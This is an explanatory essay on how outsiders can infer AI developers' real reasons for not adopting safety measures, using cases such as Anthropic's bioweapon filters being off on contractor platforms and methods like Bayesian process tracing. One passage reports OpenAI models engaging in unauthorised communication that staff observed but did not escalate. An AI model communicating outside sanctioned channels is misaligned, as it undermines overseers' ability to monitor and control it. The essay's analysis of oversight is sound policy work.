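# How to infer AI developers' real reasons for not adopting safety measures

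## What counts as a developer's real reason for leaving a safety measure unused?

A handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems. They have a fair number of known safety measures available, meaning practices that already exist, have some evidence behind them and are within the company's power to apply. Examples include filters that block dangerous answers and logs of what a model has done. Non-adoption means leaving a known measure unused, or using it in only some of the places where it applies. A company questioned about non-adoption will usually offer a reason, which may have decided the matter, been one of several, or played no part in the decision. Outsiders did not witness the decision, so they have to infer the real reason from what the company says and does, from insiders and documents, and from what changes when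 circumstances change.

Anthropic's use of its own weapons filters is a small example. In May 2025 the company began releasing models with blocking classifiers, programs that check conversations and are meant to stop the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The classifiers ran for customers, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where hired contractors talk to the models and give feedback on them. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the risk report that Anthropic published that August. Why were the filters off for contractors?

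Several explanations fit those facts. Filters get in the way of contractors whose job is to provoke bad answers, so managers may have left them off for that reason. Managers may also have thought that contractors posed little danger, or not wanted to spend the money. Or it may be that nobody noticed the filters were off. This last explanation best fits Anthropic's own account, in which a software flag meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging.

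### Establishing that the measure was missing

Before explaining why a developer left a safety measure unused, one has to check that the measure was available and unused. It must have existed at the time and applied to the case, and the developer must have been in a position to know about it. It must also have been absent, not just undisclosed.

It is usually easy to show that a safety measure existed and that the developer knew about it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of large developers, lists content filters, several kinds of classifier, and controls on who may use a model and what the model may connect to. A member company could hardly claim a year later that it had never heard of them. But we can't infer anything about a decision that a company made in January from a technique that researchers didn't publish until June.

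Showing that the measure applied takes more argument, because some exemptions are sensible. Anthropic has described letting certain users work with models whose output the classifiers do not restrict, after manually checking each user's organisation, compliance with its policies and information security. Giving an unfiltered model to a tester who has passed that check is a reasoned exception. But the reasons for having the filter still applied to the contractors. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic admits that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the lowest tier of chemical and biological threat it defines. The vast majority of the contractors could also hold open-ended conversations with the model, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

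Developers have partly written down where they think their measures apply, in frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. All twelve frameworks include safeguards for deployment, but only eight set conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework.

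A company can leave a safety measure out of its internal work without breaking its own framework, and this still counts as non-adoption. Under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a model at the "High" level needs robust safeguards against misuse before deployment and security controls during development. OpenAI calls for safeguards during development regardless of its release plans only at the "Critical" level. Anthropic now lists two such documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. One critic, Nathan Calvin, holds that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, a complaint the blogger Zvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

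The hard part is telling whether a developer isn't using a safety measure or just hasn't disclosed it. Anyone can type a forbidden question into a public product and see whether a filter stops the answer, but outsiders can't run that test on a system that only staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how the law treats AI that companies run in-house, describes such systems as combining "reduced safeguards, expanded permissions, and minimal external visibility".

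Asking developers helps only sometimes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) collects companies' answers to a questionnaire about internal deployments. One developer chose the option "No formal risk management requirements for internal deployments", which is a clear admission. Another claimed to make the same effort for internal and external use. OpenAI pointed to its framework and added that it had no model at the Critical level. When the next question listed specific safeguards, such as keeping logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, OpenAI referred back to its earlier answer. That reply doesn't show whether OpenAI kept such logs, so scoring it as a "no" would be a guess.

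The lack of a published containment plan is not enough to show that a company has no plan. Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published plans for shutting down a model that acts against its maker, and found no evidence of any plan at Meta. According to ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content*, Guidelight's chief scientist, Steven Adler, took the lack of a public plan to mean that a company is "winging it". A lawyer in the same account explained the reticence differently, saying that a company that makes too specific a promise and then fails to keep it risks a claim of deceptive marketing. If so, a company might well have a plan and sound legal grounds for not publishing it, though Adler could still be right.

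### The candidate causes

Eight possible causes of non-adoption are worth keeping apart.

- Fear of losing ground to rivals: the developer would adopt the measure if its competitors did the same, and will not accept the handicap alone.
- Direct cost or delay: the measure takes money, computing power or time that the developer would rather spend on something else, whatever its competitors do.
- Doubt that the measure works: the developer accepts that the danger is real and thinks this measure would do little about it.
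- Belief that the risk is small: the developer thinks the measure might work and sees too little danger to justify it.
- Lack of staff or expertise: the developer wants the measure and has nobody free, or nobody able, to build and run it.
- Ideological objection: the people in charge reject the measure on principle, for instance because they regard limits on what a model may say as censorship.
- Fear of legal liability: adopting or announcing the measure would create records or promises that someone could use against the developer in court.
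- Inattention or poor internal communication: nobody with the power to act considered the measure for this use, or the people who saw the need did not get through to them.

Some of these reasons are similar. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains why the company released its Fable 5 model with a very broad biology filter that also caught harmless questions. Holding the model back until the filter was more precise would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". Such a delay would matter even to a company with no competitors. Fear of rivals is a different reason, which disappears once every developer accepts the same burden. The two often occur together, since a month's delay hurts more when a competitor is about to release a better model. Asking whether the developer would adopt the measure if all its competitors had to helps to tell them apart.

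Doubt that a measure works and doubt that the risk is large also sound alike in a press statement, but testing the first means testing the filter, while testing the second means testing the model's abilities. OpenAI's questionnaire answer that it had no model at the Critical level is a claim about the size of the risk and implies nothing about whether logging or monitoring works.

Inattention differs from the other reasons because nobody weighed anything, so there is no motive to discover. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, cites a case from OpenAI's disclosures in which an internal team observed unauthorised communication by the company's models as early as late May 2026, but nobody escalated it as significant. The people who could have acted may have had no view on the matter.

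Anthropic's missing filters also look like the result of inattention. The company wrote that its risk report of February 2026 "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also wrote that finding the gap made it think other, similar problems were more likely, which it would have had little reason to conclude if it had chosen to leave the gap. Anthropic turned the classifiers on in April 2026. If expense or doubt had been keeping them off, finding the gap would not have changed much. Still, this is Anthropic's own account, and it doesn't explain why nobody looked for eleven months. Haste or a shortage of staff could have caused the inattention.

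A consideration counts as a developer's reason for leaving a safety measure unused only if it was available to someone when the choice arose. Anthropic later had one of its models screen every message that people sent on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is reassuring about the harm, but it cannot have been a reason for leaving the filters off, because nobody had checked yet.

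### Whose reason?

The people at an AI developer want different things, some procedure turns their views into a decision, and often someone else writes the explanation. "The developer's reason" can therefore mean the stated reason, which is the explanation the developer gives to the public, to regulators or to its own staff. It can also mean the motives of the individuals who decided, or the operative reason, which is the consideration whose removal would have led the developer to adopt the measure.

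These can differ even when everyone is sincere. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped binding commitments from earlier versions. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports two explanations. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold would have meant a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

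Kaplan is concerned about losing ground to competitors, while Karnofsky worries that a company will misjudge its own models when an honest assessment would require it to slow down. An agreement among competitors could have saved the commitments by addressing Kaplan's concern. It would also have eased Karnofsky's, because competitors were part of what made slowing down so frightening, though an outside body that decided whether a model had crossed the threshold might have addressed his worry too. If both men described the situation correctly, rivalry is therefore more likely to be the real reason.

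Outsiders like to guess at developers' motives, but these are especially hard to check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's criticism by listing things the company had done to its own disadvantage, including delaying a model and supporting Senate Bill 53. He added that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. He is right, and because such motives are so easy to suggest, there is good reason to distrust guesses about them. Zvi does not think these actions were schemes, but he suspects that other legitimate considerations forced the company to take several of them. If he is right, the company's concern for safety may have been sincere in those cases but made no difference, because it would have done the same thing without that concern.

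A developer's operative reason can be hard to identify when people in the company oppose a measure for different reasons. In a hypothetical case, a developer considers logging everything its staff do with an unreleased model. The chief executive objects that rivals will pull ahead, the head of the product team that the work would delay a launch by a month, and the lawyer that the logs could become evidence in a lawsuit. Each finds the other two objections unconvincing. The proposal fails, and which objection was responsible depends on how the company makes decisions.

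| How the company decides | What would have to go for the proposal to pass |
|---|---|
| The chief executive decides alone | The fear of rivals |
| A majority of the three decides | Any two of the three objections |
| Each of the three has a veto | All three objections |

There is a single operative reason only when the chief executive decides alone. When several people can each veto a measure and all of them object, removing any one objection leaves the measure blocked. Under a strict reading of the definition, none of the objections would then be operative, which is absurd, since together they blocked the measure. We can avoid this by applying the test to groups of considerations and looking for the smallest group whose joint removal would have changed the result. Considerations can also block a measure only in combination. A developer might accept a month's delay when no rival is close,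 or a close rival when the measure takes a day, but not a month's delay when a rival is close. Removing either consideration would then lead the developer to adopt the measure, so both are operative.

Under majority voting, a company can turn down a measure for reasons that most of its own leaders reject. Two of the three executives think rivals are no obstacle, two think the delay is bearable and two think the logs are legally harmless. Each objection would lose if they voted on it separately, yet all three vote against the measure. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A spokesperson who cites one of these objections in a press statement will accurately report one executive's reason but mislead readers about the company's.

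The diagnosis matters because different causes need different remedies. A law that binds every developer addresses the fear of rivals, but it doesn't help a company that never noticed the gap. An audit might have found Anthropic's missing filters, but a company that had knowingly refused a measure would learn nothing new about it from an audit. When several causes are each enough to keep a measure unused, a regulator can remove a real one, see no change, and wrongly conclude that it never mattered.

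## How can evidence separate one reason from another?

Any of the eight candidate causes is enough to leave a safety measure unused, so an outsider can infer very little about the reason from the lack of use alone. Different causes should lead developers to respond differently when circumstances change. For example, a company that doubts that a filter works should behave differently once someone improves it, but not if the company objects to filters on principle.

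A simple decision rule shows where each cause enters. It is only an illustration, and nobody at a developer need ever have done the sum. A developer that is able to apply a measure does so when

p × e × L × w > c + r + v

- p is the chance of harm, as the developer sees it.
- e is the share of that harm that the developer believes the measure would remove.
- L is the size of the harm.
- w is the weight the developer gives the harm, from 0 (it ignores it) to 1 (it counts it in full).
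- c is the direct cost of the measure, including delay.
- r is the ground the developer would lose to rivals.
- v is any objection to the measure itself.

Suppose a company puts the chance of an accident at 1% a year and the damage at $1 billion, thinks a monitoring system would prevent half of that damage, and counts the damage in full. The system is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $5 million a year, to the company. If it costs $2 million a year to run and has no other drawback, the company adopts it. If it would also lose the company $6 million a year in business to faster rivals, the company declines. The company would reverse that decision if it expected no loss to rivals, but not if the system were free to run, so the fear of rivals is the operative reason.

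Most of the causes each correspond to one term. Fear of rivals makes r large, and direct cost or delay makes c large. Doubt that the measure works makes e small, and a belief that the risk is small makes p, or sometimes L, small. Ideological objections and fear of legal liability both belong in v, since they concern having the measure at all rather than its price. The other two causes fall outside the rule, because a developer without the staff can't apply the measure, and a developer that never thought of it didn't weigh whether to adopt it.

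None of the candidate causes corresponds to w, the weight a company gives to harm to other people, because no company explains a decision by saying that it cares little about such harm. But w affects every decision. A cost of $3 million blocks a measure only if the company thinks the measure is worth less than that, and it may think so because its w is low. Critics who accuse a developer of putting profit before safety usually mean that its w is too low.

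### Beliefs and values look alike from outside

Suppose two companies face the same $1 billion accident and could each install the same monitoring system for $3 million in all. Company A thinks the chance of an accident is 0.2% and counts the damage in full. Company B thinks the chance is 1% and counts only a fifth of the damage. The system is worth $1 million to each, so both decline. Most people would judge them very differently, since A may have made an honest mistake and B is knowingly exposing others to danger. But the rule depends only on the product of p and w, which is the same for both. Each would accept only if a subsidy brought the cost below $1 million, so we can't distinguish them by changing the price.

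We can tell them apart by changing only one of the two terms. If a convincing test shows that the chance really is 1%, the system becomes worth $5 million to A, so A adopts it. B already believed this and does nothing. If a new law makes developers pay for all the damage they cause, B adopts the system and A doesn't. A large accident is less useful because it tends to raise estimates of the danger and bring lawsuits at the same time.

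Economists have the same problem when they try to infer people's preferences from their choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had read this as a preference for fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, combining two kinds of values (selfish or fair) with three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer half, but two of those are purely selfish and expect the other player to reject a low offer. Manski proposes asking people directly how probable they think the relevant events are. This would help with developers too, although a company has reasons to slant its answer if it knows the answer will affect its reputation.

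Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They were studying how a machine could learn what people want by watching their behaviour. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Such a planner always exists because it can ignore the rewards and produce the observed behaviour regardless.

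Armstrong and Mindermann's main finding is that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out these absurd planners. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and on that measure some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is an agent that wants nothing and acts as it does anyway. Another is an agent that always wants to do exactly what it is doing. And if a sensible agent with certain desires explains the behaviour, then an agent with the opposite desires, which always plans to defeat them, explains it equally well and is about as simple to describe. Watching for longer wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation.

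An AI developer's conduct alone can't show whether it was indifferent or incompetent. We would see eleven months without filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms whether a capable company did not care about them or a careful company lost track of a software flag. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point about inferring preferences from choices. Someone who fails to achieve something achievable did not necessarily want to fail.

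The result doesn't make the task hopeless. People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they could not have learned from observation alone. Anyone who studies a developer needs such assumptions too. It is reasonable to assume that companies rarely set out to defeat their own aims, and that people writing privately to colleagues mostly mean what they write. The assumption that a large company can get a simple thing done whenever its leaders want is more doubtful. Outsiders who treat every lapse as deliberate are relying on it, and they should state that they are.

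### What to expect from each cause

Under assumptions like these, we would expect different evidence from each cause. The table covers which kinds of measures a developer leaves unused, how it responds when rivals must adopt the measure too, how it responds when someone offers a ready-made version and the people to run it, and what its staff write to one another. These are tendencies, and a real company may depart from any of them.

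| Cause and term | Which measures go unused | If rivals must adopt it too | If someone offers it free | What staff write to one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of rivals (r) | Those that slow releases or annoy users | Resistance falls, and the developer may support the rule | Little change if the measure still slows releases | Competitors' launches, market share |
| Direct cost or delay (c) | The expensive ones | Little change | Adopts | Budgets, computing power, schedules |
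| Doubt that it works (e) | Those with weak results, while others against the same danger are in use | Argues for a different measure | Declines, or tests it first | Error rates, ways round the filter |
| Belief that the risk is small (p, L) | Most measures against that danger | Calls the rule unnecessary | Adopts only if it is no trouble | Reassuring test results |
| Lack of staff or expertise (not able) | Those that need scarce specialists | Asks for more time | Adopts quickly | Vacancies, backlogs, half-built tools |
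| Ideological objection (v) | Those that offend the principle, however cheap | Fights the rule | Refuses | The principle itself |
| Fear of legal liability (v) | Those that create records or promises | Little change unless the law also gives protection | Little change | Lawyers' advice, which outsiders seldom see |
| Inattention (no comparison) | No pattern by cost or merit | Changes if the rule makes somebody look | Adopts once somebody raises it | Nothing, then surprise |

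The column on rivals needs care because when a law forces every developer to adopt a measure, a developer's compliance shows only that it obeys the law. It is more informative to know whether the developer supported the law beforehand, does more than the law demands, or adopts a measure after its rivals have bound themselves in some other way. Comparing developers that a law affects with those it doesn't (difference-in-differences) also helps.

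Some causes have the same entry in one column and different entries in another. A developer held back by either high cost or a lack of staff should adopt a measure when someone offers free help. An offer of money alone should lead to quick adoption only if cost was the problem, since a company can't hire specialists who aren't available. Similarly, a developer can decline a filter because it doubts the filter works or because it thinks the risk is low. If it doubts the filter, it should still be using other measures against the same danger, because a low e applies only to the filter, while a low p applies to every measure against that danger.

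### Evidence that fits every explanation

People with a favourite explanation tend to collect facts that agree with it, without noticing that the facts also agree with other explanations. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which grew out of articles for CIA analysts, describes a procedure to counter this habit, called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, ideally with colleagues who think differently, and then lists the evidence, including the absence of things that should have happened. Using a grid, the analyst checks each piece of evidence against each explanation and deletes any evidence that is consistent with all of them. The analyst then judges the explanations by trying to reject them rather than by adding up support. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, reports how likely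 each explanation is, and names future events that would change the verdict.

The most useful idea in the procedure is what Heuer calls diagnosticity, which is how well a piece of evidence distinguishes between explanations. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness they have. Heuer's worked example asks whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement on the question, because Saddam might have said one thing and done the other, whichever he planned. Many statements by AI developers have the same problem. A company would say that it takes safety seriously under all eight causes, so the statement can't help us choose between them.

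In the case of Anthropic's contractor platforms, the length of the gap fits every explanation, so it doesn't help separate them. Anthropic ran the filters for customers throughout the gap, which is hard to reconcile with doubt that the filters worked or with a lack of people able to build them. This adds to the case for inattention.

Heuer also warns against rejecting an explanation merely because no evidence supports it yet. His example is deception, which leaves little evidence when done skilfully. A pretext is a deception of this sort, so it should stay on the list of possible explanations until some evidence counts against it.

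The method doesn't account for how probable each explanation was to begin with. Dhami and colleagues (2019) point out that its results will therefore differ from those of probability theory when some explanations start out much more probable than others. They are also surprised that the method is popular, given how little research has tested it. In a randomised trial with 50 intelligence analysts, those who had learned the method judged no more accurately than those who had not.

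### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Some evidence can substantially weaken an explanation. Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts tests of an explanation by how certain and how unique the tested prediction is. A prediction is certain if it must hold for the explanation to be true, and unique if no other explanation makes it.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true, but that could also exist if it is false. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but many innocent people were there too. If a developer says it lacked the staff to run a filter, that claim fails a hoop test if the developer was already running the filter somewhere else with people to spare. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be found only if the explanation is true, but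 that may be missing even then. A suspect holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost certainly guilty, but a suspect without one may be guilty too. For a developer, such evidence would be a message written on the day of the decision by the executive who made it, saying that logging must wait because a competitor launches in March. Few companies write such things down, so the absence of a message would prove little.

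Van Evera calls a test doubly decisive when its prediction is both certain and unique, as when a security camera films the robbers' faces. When the prediction is neither, he calls the test a straw in the wind, and its result adds a little weight but isn't decisive. He concedes that most predictions in political science are this weak. The same is true of most evidence about AI companies.

People can agree on the evidence and still disagree about which kind of test it is. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) takes an example from a Sherlock Holmes story about a timid man suspected of a savage killing. Someone who thinks a timid man could never do such a thing will rule him out, but someone who thinks it only unlikely will keep him on the list. Van Evera describes a similar dispute over the Spanish-American War of 1898. Some historians believe that American leaders conspired to start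 the war to seize the Philippines. Others reply that the leaders' diaries and private letters never mention a plot, and the believers answer that good conspirators don't keep records. The two sides disagree about how likely a conspiracy was to leave a trace.

If a damning email would be strong evidence of a hidden motive, then finding nothing incriminating in a proper search of the company's documents is at least weak evidence against one.

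### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' theorem combines several pieces of weak evidence without sorting them into kinds. We start with a probability for each explanation, called the prior. We then estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if that explanation were true, multiply the prior by these estimates, and rescale the results so they add up to 1. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend this method for process tracing, the attempt to explain a single event from detailed evidence about how it happened. They advise imagining a world where the explanation is true and asking how surprising the evidence would be there.

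In a hypothetical example, a developer leaves a monitoring system unused for two years, then adopts it within weeks of an accident in the industry. Later, somebody leaks a message in which a manager connects the system to worries about release dates. There are four explanations to consider for the two-year delay.

| | Rivalry | Doubt about the measure | Lack of capacity | Low perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
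| Prior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of adoption within weeks | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Probability after the adoption | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Chance of such a message | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability after the message | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

For rivalry, the first step is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The other three products are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.12, which brings the total to 0.38, and 0.20 ÷ 0.38 = 0.53. (Because of rounding, some rows add up to slightly more than 1.) The likelihoods are invented, but they reflect how an accident would affect a developer under each explanation. Fast adoption is most likely if the developer had underestimated the danger, because an accident corrects that estimate. An accident also puts pressure on every developer at once, so a company that fears its rivals loses less ground by adopting the measure. But an accident doesn't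 make a bad monitor work, and a company without the necessary staff can't hire them in a few weeks.

The adoption raises the probability of rivalry from 0.40 to 0.53, even though the adoption is slightly more probable under low perceived risk (0.60) than under rivalry (0.50). Rivalry gains only because the adoption is strong evidence against doubt and lack of capacity. We compare two explanations using the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. The message separates rivalry from low perceived risk because it is three times as probable under rivalry.

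The strength of a piece of evidence depends on which explanations are being compared. Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with a suspect's glove found at the scene of a murder. The glove is damning if the only other suspect is a stranger, but means much less if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. They therefore advise against comparing an explanation with its bare denial. For example, "it wasn't rivalry" covers several different situations, and we can't estimate how likely a message would be under that denial without first saying what those situations are.

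Fairfield and Charman's own test case is a Chilean reform of 2005 that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition accepted the reform because the president had publicly tied the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign, so defending it would have lost them votes. Government insiders told her that their coalition had discussed scrapping the subsidy several times before but had given up each time because the right resisted. One rival explanation was that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus. Those institutions hadn't changed, so they should have produced agreement earlier, and Fairfield and Charman judge the insiders' account about 1,000 times more probable on Fairfield's explanation than on this one. Another rival was that the right's wealthy supporters no longer had much money in the relevant assets. They judge the same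 account only about twice as probable on Fairfield's explanation as on that one.

The arithmetic also can't show that the true explanation is missing from the list. Suppose we add inattention to the monitoring example, with a prior of 0.2 and likelihoods of 0.7 for the adoption and 0.1 for the message, and scale the other priors down. The probability of rivalry falls from 0.79 to 0.64, and inattention comes second at 0.19. Fairfield and Charman say that anyone who thinks of a new explanation partway through should start over and assign the priors again.

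They also require explanations that exclude one another, which is awkward when a decision has several causes. They deal with this by listing each mixture of causes as a separate explanation, such as "mainly rivalry" and "rivalry and cost about equally". This is correct in principle, but the list soon becomes long.

### Counting one source twice

Suppose two news outlets report the leaked message, and both got it from the same former employee. Someone who treats the reports as independent will multiply by the message's likelihoods twice. The probability of rivalry then rises from 0.79 to 0.92, and counting a third such report would raise it to 0.97, although nobody has learned anything new about the developer.

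The second report's value as evidence depends on how likely it was under each explanation, given the first report. An outlet that repeats a good story will do so whichever explanation is true, so the second report is about equally likely under all four and doesn't help distinguish them. If the second outlet has examined the document itself, its report adds only confidence that the message is genuine.

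For the same reason, Fairfield and Charman treat the evidence as "this source stated X" and not as X. In the monitoring example, suppose a real message would always be reported, and that if none exists there is a 5% chance that somebody invents or misreads one. The likelihood of a report under rivalry is then 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 0.335. The likelihood rises proportionally more under the other explanations, so the probability of rivalry ends at 0.73 instead of 0.79. Someone with a grudge might be more than 5% likely to invent a message, which would make the report weaker evidence.

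Two sources can depend on each other even if neither copied the other. In the Chilean case, a finance ministry official and the former president both credited the president's appeal. Fairfield and Charman counted their statements as one item because the two had presumably discussed the reform at length and come to share a view of it. The story also flattered the government, which might have told it even if it were untrue, so they judged that the combined statements favoured Fairfield's explanation by only ten to one. The same caution applies when two executives give the same reason for their company's decision, particularly if a press office prepared them both.

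### The numbers are subjective

The likelihoods are guesses. Nobody can measure the chance that a company afraid of its rivals would produce a particular message, so an analyst who already suspects that rivalry is the reason can choose numbers that confirm it. A figure like 0.79 also looks more exact than the guesses behind it.

Fairfield and Charman accept much of this. They write that numbers may hide the vagueness of ordinary words behind false precision, and that when the evidence is mixed, small changes in the guesses can reverse the result. They have found that a day or two of training isn't enough, and that people's reasoning may get worse before it improves. Their full analysis of the Chilean case is longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. Even so, *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett, 2021) defends the approach against critics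 who doubt that it is worth the effort.

Analysts can reasonably answer the charge of subjectivity by writing down the likelihoods before seeing the evidence, varying them afterwards, and reporting only the conclusions that hold throughout. Writing them down first makes it harder to fit the numbers to a preferred answer. For example, an analyst who decided in advance that fast adoption after an accident would be evidence of low perceived risk can't later present such adoption as proof of rivalry. The next table varies the likelihoods in the monitoring example.

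| What changes | Rivalry | Low perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| All four priors are 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| The message has a likelihood of 0.2 under every explanation but rivalry | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| The message is equally likely under all four explanations | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Inattention joins the list | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The figure of 0.79 doesn't hold across the rows. Managers everywhere worry about release dates, so the third and fourth rows may well be more realistic than the first. Rivalry still comes first in every row, and doubt about the measure and lack of capacity never rise above 0.11. An honest report would give the order of the explanations and a range for rivalry of roughly one half to four fifths.

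Even the ranking of the two explanations depends on the priors. Together, the adoption and the message multiply the odds of rivalry over low perceived risk by 2.5. Someone who initially thought low perceived risk three times as probable as rivalry could reason correctly and still think it more probable afterwards. Fairfield and Charman suggest reporting the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own priors, which at least shows whether two people disagree about the evidence or about the priors. They regard evidence as decisive at a ratio of about 1,000 to one, far above the 2.5 here. Settling the disagreement would require evidence that is much more probable under one explanation than under the other, such as the developer's response when its rivals have to adopt the measure too.

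## Can developers' own explanations be taken at face value?

We can weigh a developer's explanation for not using a safety measure by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the developer would be to give that explanation if it were the real reason than if it weren't. For most public statements this ratio is close to 1, even when everyone involved is honest, so they are weak evidence of the real reason.

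### How honest statements mislead

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making if it is false. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from it in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't, the listener makes a decision that affects them both, and the two want similar but not identical outcomes.

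For example, suppose a regulator is setting the leniency of a monitoring rule on a scale from 0 to 100. The regulator wants the leniency to match the burden of monitoring, which only the developer knows, and considers every value equally likely. The developer wants the rule to be 10 points more lenient than that. If the regulator trusted the developer's figure, the developer would overstate the burden by 10 points. The regulator knows this, so an exact figure from the developer isn't credible.

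The developer can still credibly tell the regulator whether the burden is above or below 30. If it says "below 30", the regulator assumes the middle of that range and sets the leniency at 15. If it says "above 30", the regulator sets the leniency at 65. A developer with a burden of exactly 30 wants a leniency of 40, which is equally far from both. A developer with a higher burden does best by truthfully saying "above", and one with a lower burden does best by truthfully saying "below". However, a developer with a burden of 35 gives the same answer as one with a burden of 95. If the developer wanted a leniency 25 or more points above its burden, the regulator could learn nothing from its answer.

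A company that tells legislators a measure would be "very burdensome" is giving this kind of answer. The statement may be true, but it doesn't show whether the company could tolerate the burden. Real statements are somewhat more informative than the model implies, because it leaves out reputation and fact-checking.

The audience also affects which reason a company gives. The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940) that people mostly state motives when someone questions their conduct, and that they draw on reasons their listeners accept. An executive explaining why the company did not adopt a safety measure might cite foreign competition to legislators, false alarms to engineers and lost revenue to investors. All three reasons could be true, but each audience would have a different idea of which one was decisive. Some motives, such as indifference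 to harm, are acceptable to no audience, so we learn nothing when companies don't state them.

Mills also thought that people ask themselves beforehand what they could say if challenged, and sometimes drop a plan because they have no good answer. If so, having an acceptable excuse can be part of why a company skips a safety measure, because it might not have done so without one.

Lawyers further limit how companies word their explanations, which makes the statements more trustworthy but the omissions harder to guess. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers whether their agreements with staff contained clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI answered that some confidentiality clauses could affect public disclosure, with exceptions for reports inside the company or to regulators. It also said it had no non-disparagement clauses "except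 in specific cases" where someone had entered a mutual agreement with the company. Another answer included the phrase "Notwithstanding the way this question is worded". Such careful answers are probably accurate, since a false one could be expensive, but the reader can't tell how many "specific cases" there were.

The speaker may also not know the real reason. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it could have mattered, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour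 with a plausible theory, much as a bystander would.

Later psychologists thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim in a way that was hard to refute. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report accurately on what they were paying attention to, especially if asked at the time. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers may have inspected the stockings from left to right, found no difference and chosen the last pair. Position would then have affected the choice only through the order of inspection, and a shopper who denied that it mattered wouldn't have been so far wrong.

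Executives who spend a month arguing about whether to log their staff's use of a model are better placed to explain their decision than the shoppers were. They can remember the arguments, and may have minutes. They are less likely to know why one argument persuaded them, or why some other measure never reached the agenda. So it makes sense to trust their account of what they discussed more than their account of why they decided as they did.

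### A convenient reason can still be true

This scepticism can go too far, because a company's explanation can be evidence of its real reason even if the company might also give it when it's false. Suppose we think there is a 40% chance that a company's real reason is fear of rivals. If it is, there is perhaps a 90% chance that the company will say so. If it isn't, there is perhaps a 60% chance that the company will still say so because it sounds respectable. Hearing the explanation then raises our estimate from 40% to 50%. If every company gave this explanation regardless of the truth, the estimate would stay at 40%.

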